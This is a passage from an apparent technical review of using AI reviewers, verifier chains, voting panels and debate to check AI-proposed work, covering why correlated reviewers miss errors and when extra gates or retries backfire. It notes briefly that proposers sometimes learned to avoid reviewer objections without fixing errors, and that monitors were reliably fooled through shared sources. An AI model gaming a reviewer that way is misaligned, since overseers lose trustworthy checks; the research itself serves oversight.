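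A separate reviewing agent receives the proposal as input, as in Tsui's user-message condition, so even a copy of the proposer could catch some errors that the proposer would leave alone. But Tsui's main figure is for inserted errors. When models saw errors that they had really made and left uncorrected, presented as part of someone else's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many errors the models could have caught, because they may have missed the rest for lack of knowledge or for some other reason. Either way, most of the errors got past the same model that made them, which is discouraging for a team considering a copy of the proposer as its reviewer.

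The experiment also doesn't show that models are biased toward their own work, because Tsui changed where the text appeared in the conversation, not who had written it. One dataset used simple inserted errors, another used errors from GPT-4.1, and the third used errors from other models' solutions.

### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

Some systems now run a computer experiment, write a paper about it and have an automated reviewer score the paper. If the writer and the reviewer apply the same standard for what a good paper looks like, a high score may be only weak evidence that the finding is true. An audit could test this by giving one reviewer papers with known flaws, some written by AI systems and some by people, and comparing how often it accepts each kind.

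The material for such an audit is often missing. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of 24 research systems released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. Of the nine systems that ran the whole research cycle on their own, only one had its results checked externally within that cycle, and it predated language-model agents. These rates are approximate, because the survey's coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

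The indirect evidence gives little reason to trust the scores. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones in its own work. Shin and colleagues (2025) found that model-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and overlook novelty more than human experts' reviews do. Aletheia had a related weakness on the Erdős problems, where some of its supposedly new solutions turned out to be old. A second AI reviewer that also overlooked novelty would probably not have caught them.

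### A fresh session or another model?

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) compared ways of making a reviewer more independent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song then ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions. Claude reviewed its own work, either in the original conversation or in new sessions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models also reviewed it. A program checked which planted errors each review had found.

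Scores were low overall on Song's measure, F1, which is high only if a reviewer finds many of the planted errors and makes few other complaints. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, while Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation. Claude's fresh-session score was not significantly different from either of the other two. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it, so coming from another company did not make up for lower capability.

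The outside model was more useful as a second reviewer. The table shows how many planted errors at least one of two reviews found. One GPT-5.4 session failed, so comparisons with two GPT-5.4 reviews leave out one artifact.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once, GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, 29 artifacts | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
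| Claude once, GPT-5.4 once, 29 artifacts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more than two Claude reviews did (p = 0.006), but not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews did (p = 0.184). The gain may therefore have come partly or mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of these artifacts. In Tanveer's pilot, a reviewer from another family did better than self-review, but the same question was left open.

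Song's data on overlap suggest a real difference between the models. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, while Claude and an outside model shared 37% to 46%. But the two models' mistakes were still correlated. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, whereas independent reviewers with those totals would have found about 96.

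Using a different model as the reviewer can also introduce errors from gaps in that model's knowledge. Song attributed about 9% of the outside reviewers' unmatched complaints to the reviewer's own training. These were mostly claims that tools or features in Claude's text did not exist. The best reviewer also varied with the type of work. Every outside reviewer beat every Claude condition on the tutorials, while Claude in a fresh session had the best score on code. Song did not test these differences for significance.

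The data have serious weaknesses, most of which Song reports. Song excluded one full run of 30 same-conversation reviews after an audit found that 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song also excluded 14 failed sessions that had originally counted as reviews with no findings, leaving 856. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check against. In the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, but the scoring program matched them partly by Korean keywords. It may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

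The headline comparison also used one of the better combinations of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair found more errors than the best Claude pair, but these combinations reuse the same reviews, so they are not separate experiments.

A more basic limitation of planted errors is that Claude knew they were wrong when it inserted them, whereas some of a proposer's natural mistakes come from gaps in its knowledge. A same-model reviewer may well do worse on those, as Tsui's models did, in which case using a different model as reviewer could help more than Song found.

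### Which kinds of independence have support?

The case for giving the reviewer a separate context is modest. Separation helps models that would otherwise continue from their own errors, but Song found no significant benefit from a fresh session with a recent model. The fresh reviewer also lacked the original request, so that comparison didn't isolate the effect of the new session. A new session adds little overhead and is a sensible default, but a team shouldn't treat it as an independent reviewer.

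There is better evidence for using a different model as the reviewer. In Song's experiment, outside models found partly different errors, and in the leaderboard studies, some pairs of models shared far more mistakes than others. But accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them, and no experiment here fully separates the benefit of a different model from that of a better one. A team can measure the overlap directly by running candidate reviewers on a sample of its proposer's real mistakes, since the model with the highest general score may not be the most useful reviewer.

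Independent evidence has the strongest argument for it but the least direct testing. A reviewer that can run a program, look up an original record or ask the user what a vague request meant may catch mistakes that both models would make from the text alone. The gains that Luo and colleagues' command-line agents made while running programs are consistent with this. Song varied only whether the reviewer saw the original request. Withholding it raised the scores of the two Google models by 2 to 3 points and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged, but Song did not test these differences either. An experiment that kept the reviewing model fixed and changed only its source of evidence would be much more informative.

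## Do more reviewers or more retries make a gate safer?

A team whose reviewer misses too many errors could run several reviewers on each change and merge it only if they all accept. The team could also let the proposer retry after each rejection until a change passes. Extra reviewers help less than a simple calculation suggests, and extra retries can lower the share of merged changes that are correct.

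### If reviewers made independent mistakes

Approval by the example reviewer, which passes 90% of correct changes and 30% of wrong ones, triples the odds that a change is correct. Now add another reviewer with the same error rates, and suppose that the two make their mistakes independently. The new reviewer also passes 90% of the correct changes that reach it and 30% of the wrong ones, so the odds triple again. If *k* such gates must all accept, the odds that a surviving change is correct are

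(odds before review) × [(1 − *r*)/*a*]ᵏ,

where *a* is the false-accept rate and *r* the false-rejection rate, as before. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, five gates give 27 to 1, which means that 96% of the surviving changes are correct.

Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that enough independent gates can bring reliability as close to 100% as the team likes, as long as each approval raises the odds that the work is correct, even slightly. The number of gates needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds, so high reliability seems to require few gates. But the chain also discards correct work. Each gate passes 90% of it, so only 59% gets through all five. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were correct, about 59 correct changes and 2 wrong ones would merge.

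### Later gates face the errors that fooled earlier ones

The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that a proposer makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and that the reviewer passes 10% of the obvious errors and 50% of the subtle ones. The average false-accept rate is still 30%. On average, the first check passes 5 obvious errors and 25 subtle ones. When the reviewer checks those 30 again, it passes 13, or 43%, because 25 of the 30 are subtle. A third check passes 48% of those 13.

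Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this selection effect into a general formula. Each of the proposer's errors has its own false-accept rate *a*, and an error with rate *a* passes *k* checks with probability *a*ᵏ. If the reviewer never rejects correct work and *b* is the base rate, the share of surviving work that is right is

*b* / [*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*ₖ],

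where *m*ₖ is the average of *a*ᵏ over all the proposer's errors. When the rates vary, the average of *a*ᵏ is larger than the average rate raised to the power *k*. The independent calculation is therefore right for one gate and too optimistic for any larger number.

The correlation *ρ* between two verdicts on the same wrong answer measures this variation. It is 0 if all errors are equally easy to catch, and 1 if the reviewer catches each error either always or never. Han's main example has a base rate of 50%, an average false-accept rate of 30%, no false rejections and a *ρ* of 0.3. The last column of the table follows from the distribution of rates that Han assumes.

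| Gates | Share right, if independent | Share right, with correlation | Errors reaching the last gate that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

With five gates, the real failure rate is about 20 times the rate the team would calculate by assuming the gates err independently, and with ten it is about 3,000 times. A team that wanted 99% of the work that passes every gate to be right would plan for four gates but need 15. Each extra gate would remove 70% of the remaining errors if the gates were independent, but with this correlation the team eventually has to double the number of gates to remove about two-thirds of them.

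### Errors that no gate catches

In that example, every error has some chance of being caught, so enough gates would eventually catch nearly all of them. A true blind spot sets a lower limit on what gates can achieve. Suppose that the reviewer never catches 10% of the proposer's errors. With a base rate of 50%, the correct half of the work survives any number of gates, and so does a tenth of the wrong half. The share of surviving work that is right can't rise above

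0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91%.

Approval by any number of these gates can multiply the odds that the work is correct by at most 1/0.10, or 10. If a weaker proposer is right only 10% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to at most 10 to 9, which is a probability of about 53%. Getting from even odds to a 99% probability would require a blind spot that covers no more than about 1% of the proposer's errors.

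Nobody knows how large the blind spots of current reviewers are. Han cites Tsui's 64.5% as the share of their own errors that models miss when they check their work, but that figure is a relative drop in accuracy on inserted errors, so it can't be used to calculate a ceiling.

The ceiling applies to gates that share a blind spot, so a different kind of reviewer can raise it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the chance of two checks both missing an error is

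(miss rate of the first check) × (miss rate of the second on errors that the first missed).

A team should therefore test a second reviewer on the errors its current reviewer passed before adding it. In Han's example, the same reviewer misses 51% of those errors when run again, so 15% of all errors get past both checks. A less accurate reviewer would be a better addition if it missed 40% of errors regardless of whether the first one caught them, because only 12% of all errors would get past both.

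### When another gate makes the results worse

Real reviewers also reject correct work, and some correct answers are harder to get accepted than others. In another of Han's examples, the reviewer passes on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and both rates vary from answer to answer. Half the answers are again right before review. Of the answers that pass one gate, 69% are right, and this share rises to 78.7% after five gates. It then falls, reaching 62% after 20 gates, where the calculation that assumes independent gates predicts almost 100%.

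The sixth gate is the first to do harm, because it passes about 78% of the wrong answers that reach it and only 76% of the right ones. By then, most of the remaining wrong answers are ones that the reviewer nearly always accepts, while few of the right answers are. Even the best chain here, which has five gates, passes just 18% of the right answers.

Adding gates can help at first but eventually do harm, which Han calls the "eventually harm" case. If errors that the reviewer almost always accepts are more common than right answers that it almost always accepts, a long enough chain of gates ends up favouring the errors. A good average record doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the first gate helps.

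Requiring a majority instead of unanimity rejects less correct work, but adding votes can still make approvals less reliable. Suppose one judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while a majority of several judges accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The single judge's approval doubles the odds that an answer is right, but the majority's approval multiplies them by only 1.8.

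Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that extra votes lower the reliability of approved answers exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. They did not meet it on the science questions in GPQA, so whether extra votes do harm depends on the task.

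### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

A team can estimate *ρ* by collecting its proposer's wrong answers and having the reviewer judge each one twice. The reviewer has to run with some randomness, since otherwise the second verdict only repeats the first. Suppose that there are 1,000 wrong answers and the reviewer accepts 300 of them each time. If the verdicts were independent, it would accept about 90 answers both times. If it actually accepts 153 both times, then

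*ρ* = (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3.

The wrong answers must come from the proposer that the team will use.

Two verdicts are too few to locate the ceiling. In a simulation, Han compared a reviewer that always passed 10% of errors with one that passed the same errors 97% of the time. The ceilings are 91% and 100%, but the results looked almost the same with five verdicts per error. Han could tell the reviewers apart with 50. The difference hardly matters for a short chain of gates, because an error that passes one gate 97% of the time still has an 86% chance of passing all five in a chain of that length.

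Han validated the theory only on synthetic data. Fitted to eight verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated items, the model predicted 95.4% reliability after five gates, and the true value was 95.3%. But the simulation used the theory's own assumptions, so the result shows that the estimation works and gives little evidence about whether real reviewers behave this way. The theory also treats all the gates as interchangeable, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one reviewer but less so for a mixture of models, programs and people.

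### How many independent reviewers is a panel worth?

For a panel that votes, survey statistics offers a simpler summary. The average of *n* votes is less stable when the votes tend to be wrong together. If every pair of voters has the same correlation *ρ* between their errors, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent voters. The panel is therefore worth

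*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent votes. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. However many reviewers the team adds, the number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

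9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a team needs labelled answers to find out which judge is best.

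Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Choosing one judge from each of the seven families did not help, as that panel was worth 1.93 independent votes. The three most correlated pairs, led by Claude and Gemini, each combined judges from different companies, which fits the leaderboard studies.

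Some items were ambiguous, so a judge that disagreed with the human majority was not always clearly wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. On the main test, asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

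These were classification tasks, and the correlation could be higher or lower among reviewers of code or proofs. Kohli's correlation covers all items, while Han's covers only the proposer's errors, so a team can't use 0.391 in Han's formulas.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a higher number, 3.51 independent judges, for a panel of ten open models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Ignoring correlation can also mislead a team testing its reviewers. In the study, the same 1,000 votes gave a statistically significant result when the analysis treated each vote as independent (*z* = 2.03), but not when it treated each pair of answers as one observation (*z* = 1.52).

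### Retrying until something passes

Suppose that a proposer can't solve a problem, and the system lets it keep trying until the reviewer accepts an answer. Every attempt is wrong, and each has a 30% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong answer passes within two tries is 51%. Within five, it is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

Correlation between attempts lowers this figure. If the proposer keeps making the same mistake, a reviewer that caught it once will probably catch it again. Suppose the false-accept rate varies between problems as it does between errors in Han's main example, but stays the same for every attempt at a given problem. Then a wrong answer has a 64% chance of passing within five tries. If the reviewer always gave the same verdict on a problem's wrong answers, the chance would stay at 30%. So the correlation that weakens a chain of gates also makes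 retries less dangerous on a problem the proposer can't solve.

Some evidence suggests that errors do cluster in this way. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a small model answered each of about 25,000 mathematics questions eight times, and rule-based programs marked the answers. The marking errors within each group of eight had a correlation of 0.53, making the eight verdicts equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Errors involving fractions and square roots clustered more than those involving percent signs. The programs were not language models, and some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

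The figure can also rise above 83% if the proposer reads the reviewer's objections and uses them to guide its retries. It may learn to avoid objections without fixing the error, as the AI co-mathematician's proposers sometimes did.

Retries also increase the share of merged changes that come from problems the proposer can't solve. Suppose the example reviewer checks changes for 100 bugs, 50 that the proposer always fixes and 50 that it never fixes. After one attempt at each bug, 15 wrong changes merge and 75% of the merged changes are correct. With up to five attempts per bug, practically all 50 correct changes merge, but so do about 42 wrong ones, and the correct share falls to 55%. Of the 40 changes that the reviewer rejects on the first attempt, 35 are for bugs that the proposer can't fix, so a rejection is a reason to escalate as well as to retry.

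If the proposer instead had a 50% chance on every attempt at every bug, retries would leave the share at 75% and only increase the number of merged changes. Real proposers are between these extremes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a competition mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The estimate from its actual record on each problem is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On those problems, retries mostly give a fallible reviewer more chances to accept a wrong answer.

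With many more attempts, the same model produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. Under Iyengar's formula for retries, more attempts can't close this kind of gap when the reviewer makes mistakes, because the chance of returning a right answer levels off at the share of accepted attempts that are right.

Han suggests that false rejections cost a retrying system time but not accuracy, because the proposer can always produce another answer. A formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) implies otherwise. If the system retries until an answer passes all its checks, the chance that it returns a wrong answer is

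(chance that an attempt is wrong and passes) / (chance that any attempt passes).

A reviewer that rejects more correct attempts makes a wrong answer more likely to be the first one that passes. Suppose half of all attempts are correct and the reviewer accepts 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts all correct attempts, 23% of returned answers are wrong, but if it rejects half of them, that rises to 37.5%.

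Adding gates also means more attempts and checks. In Han's example with false rejections, a system with one gate needs about two attempts and two checks for each answer it returns, and 69% of its answers are right. With five gates, 79% are right, but each answer takes almost nine attempts and, if every gate runs each time, about 43 checks.

### Reviewers that read the same record

Two reviewers with no shared blind spots will still fail together if they rely on the same faulty information. Suppose a manager withdraws approval for a database change, but a cached copy of the record still lists it as approved. Any number of models can read that copy correctly and accept the change.

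Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, separated the effect of a new model from the effect of new evidence. They wrote 48 templates for tasks such as restarting jobs and changing access rights, and used them to generate 2,880 simulated scenarios, most with planted faults such as outdated records. Two small models proposed actions. Qwen3-4B then checked each proposal against a record from the same source as the proposer's. A second check used either Qwen3-4B again or Phi-4-mini, and read either that record or an independently updated copy. An action went ahead only if both checks approved it.

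The table shows how often both checks approved the 849 unsafe proposals in the held-out test set. The last column covers the cases where the shared source was outdated.

| Second check | Unsafe proposals approved | With the shared source outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 91.5% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% | 81.7% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% | 9.8% |
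| Different model, independent source | 22.9% | 7.3% |

Changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for changing the model. The result was similar when simple rules with independent errors replaced the language models, so it doesn't depend on this particular pair of models. An independent source helped much less when it was outdated too. Even a different model reading it left 41.4% of unsafe proposals approved.

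Repeating the check on the shared source did not make the gate safer. When the system carried out every proposal, 44.2% of the test scenarios ended in an unsafe action. One check of the shared source reduced this to 33.2%, and a majority vote of three such checks by the same model gave 33.3%. A single check of the independent source, which cost the same as those three checks at the study's assumed prices, reduced it to 16.5%.

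Part of that gain came from rejecting more proposals, both safe and unsafe. Switching from the shared source to the independent one raised Qwen3-4B's false-rejection rate from 12.1% to 26.5% and lowered its false-accept rate from 75.0% to 37.3%. This made it a better gate but still a weak one, because its approval multiplied the odds that an action was safe by only about 2.0, up from 1.2 with the shared source.

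The size of the effect also depends on how often the researchers made the shared source faulty, and would be smaller in a system with reliable records. The reviewer must also be able to use the new evidence. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions about financial tables, Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, so access to the correct table no longer helped.

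Other evidence favours counting independent sources over counting votes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling them involved a shared source. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. In their own study of 95 failed agent runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling, so these rates are approximate. They suggest that a reviewer could often find new evidence in the run's own record, without access to another system.

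Fresh evidence can still become outdated between the check and the action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a real database, in 36 episodes where another program wrote to it after the last check. Every gate that relied only on reviewers let through the same 12 unsafe changes, whether or not it had read an independent source. A gate that checked all the safety conditions inside the same database transaction as the change let through no unsafe changes in 216 episodes of various kinds. This requires a program that can check every condition. When the check left out approvals and some other preconditions, nine unsafe changes got through.

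## Is debate between agents better than a single critic?

Researchers use "debate" for two arrangements. In judged debate, two agents argue over an answer in front of a separate judge, usually one weaker than either of them. The case for this arrangement depends on the agents exposing each other's mistakes. In convergent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a vote settles any remaining disagreement. This arrangement depends on the agents learning from each other.

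### How judged debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. The game has five steps:

1. Two agents receive a question or a proposed action.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
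4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to beat the other.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, and an opponent can refute it by pointing out one flaw that the judge can recognize. In the paper's example, two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a full list of arguments about both places, because the agents pick out the argument that matters.

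A mathematical example shows why lying might be harder in a debate. Suppose an agent gives a false count of the prime numbers below a billion. The judge can't check the total, so the agent must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must also be false, and the opponent points to it. The agent then has to split that half in the same way. After about 30 splits, the two agents disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

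Irving and colleagues express this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can check a written solution to any problem in the class NP. The same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is widely believed to be much larger, if two perfect debaters argue in front of it. But this result assumes perfect play. In the prime-counting game, for example, the opponent must know which half of the range contains the false count to expose the lie.

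In the original theory, the honest debater might also have to simulate another AI system for an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The judge can still be a weak point, however. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines the same concern using generated debates in which the facts stay fixed while a separate plan controls how the speaker presents them.

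### Early experiments with judges

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, an honest agent and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. Part of that gain came from leaving the judge only two digits to compare. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest agent won 74.4% of the time.

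The liar did best when it claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. This is probably because the agents could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest agent couldn't show that a stroke was missing. An agent arguing against a code change would have a similar problem if it could quote only lines from the change, because many bugs are missing checks.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about a text that the judge could not read. Two stronger models with access to the text argued for different answers. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, and human judges 88%. Without the debate, the models scored 48%, about what guessing between two answers would give, and the humans scored 60%. Optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate,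 which supports the claim that the truth has an advantage in debate.

These results don't show that debate helps a judge who can see all the evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, covered a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weaker models as judges. They compared three arrangements:

- Debate. Two agents argue for different answers in front of the judge.
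- Consultancy. One agent argues for an answer, and the judge asks it questions.
- Direct answering. The judge answers alone.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant to argue for the right or wrong answer. But it consistently beat direct answering only on the reading tasks, where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, the results were mixed.

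Random assignment also makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because a proposer normally argues for the answer it thinks is right. When Kenton and colleagues let the agents choose which answer to defend, debate still convinced judges of wrong answers less often than consultancy did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A reviewer that reads only a proposer's defence of its own change is also in that position.

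### Judged debate with current models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a gate. The proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic running on the same model then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge, which can see the task and the solution, marks the solution correct or incorrect. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it rejects. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues alone.

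The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer an abstract rule and produce the correct grid. The score was macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't get a high score by always giving the same verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Change from adding the critic |
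|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's false-accept rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its false-rejection rate roughly unchanged. If a critic cut the example reviewer's false-accept rate from 30% to 21%, the reviewer's approval would multiply the odds that work is correct by about 4.3 instead of 3.

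Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the successful pairs, judges checked solutions for themselves in at least 78% of the correct verdicts examined. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarized what the two sides had said.

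Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. A team that wants a better verdict on one piece of work can therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. Elasky and colleagues didn't test it in training, where rebuttals could still be useful.

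Even the judge may add little. In the successful pairs, judges that saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic, so using the critic's own verdict would have worked about as well. A team might keep the judge because it doesn't trust the critic to be honest, but this experiment gave the critic no incentive to mislead.

The evidence is still limited. It covers only five pairs, and a simpler prompt cut the gain for the large Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3. Every judge also came from the same developer as the agents it judged. Elasky and colleagues report that adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the code problems, but they didn't test this on the puzzles.

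Other recent results don't show that debate generally helps an automated judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, all about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the people correct their judgments, but its effect on weaker models ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy. A gate that runs without people can't rely on the human results. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate did best, but success rates in all four games fell as the system under oversight became stronger.

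### Convergent debate and plain voting

Du and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced a version of debate without a judge. Suppose three agents answer an arithmetic question, two with 42 and one with 48. Each then reads the other two solutions and answers again. After a few rounds, the system returns the answer they agree on, or the most common one. The hope is that whichever agents are wrong will notice their mistake when they see a correct solution. Du and colleagues found that, across six tasks, this beat a single model working through the problem or reflecting on its own answer.

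Asking three agents also allows a vote, which can raise accuracy without any discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much voting contributes. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and took a majority vote before and after debate. They varied how many of the other agents each one could see and the number of debate rounds.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
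|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Voting alone scored higher than the best version of debate on both Qwen and Llama. For Qwen, the whole difference comes from one arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99% and that version of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two are practically tied, at 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate. For Llama, voting still leads by about 2 points when the arithmetic benchmark is excluded. Voting and debate also scored almost the same in a test on a larger Qwen model. In one test on medical questions, agents with different assigned roles did slightly better with debate, 84.2% against 82.4%.

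Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which agents count each other's answers. For example, three agents might each have an urn with two balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each agent draws a ball to choose its answer and puts it back, so it has a two-thirds chance of being right. Each then adds three balls to its own urn, one for each agent's answer. On average, two of the three new balls are "right", so the average share of "right" balls stays at two-thirds. This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

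Debate moves some groups towards the right answer and others away from it. Each urn ends up with five "right" balls out of six if all three first answers are right, but only two out of six if all are wrong. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 74.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% after one round of debate, because the same first answers have influenced all the agents, making them more likely to be wrong together.

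The model assumes that agents count answers without weighing arguments, which are the reason for having a debate. It therefore doesn't prove that arguments never have an effect. In the experiments, though, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) credits Hu and colleagues with a competing account that gives conditions under which debate can beat a vote.

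Choi and colleagues also tested a version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy with this rule was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% from voting. When the researchers protected the majority's answer instead, accuracy was higher than in ordinary debate but slightly lower than with voting. The first rule requires someone who already knows the right answer, and it gives the agents extra attempts. But some gates do have a program that can recognize correct work, and there discussion could be useful for producing more candidates to check.

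### How a group loses a right answer

Agents can also abandon correct answers because they conform to their peers. Suppose two of three agents give the correct answer, 42, and the third confidently answers 48. A vote before any discussion would return 42. But if one of the first two switches to 48 during the discussion, the group returns 48.

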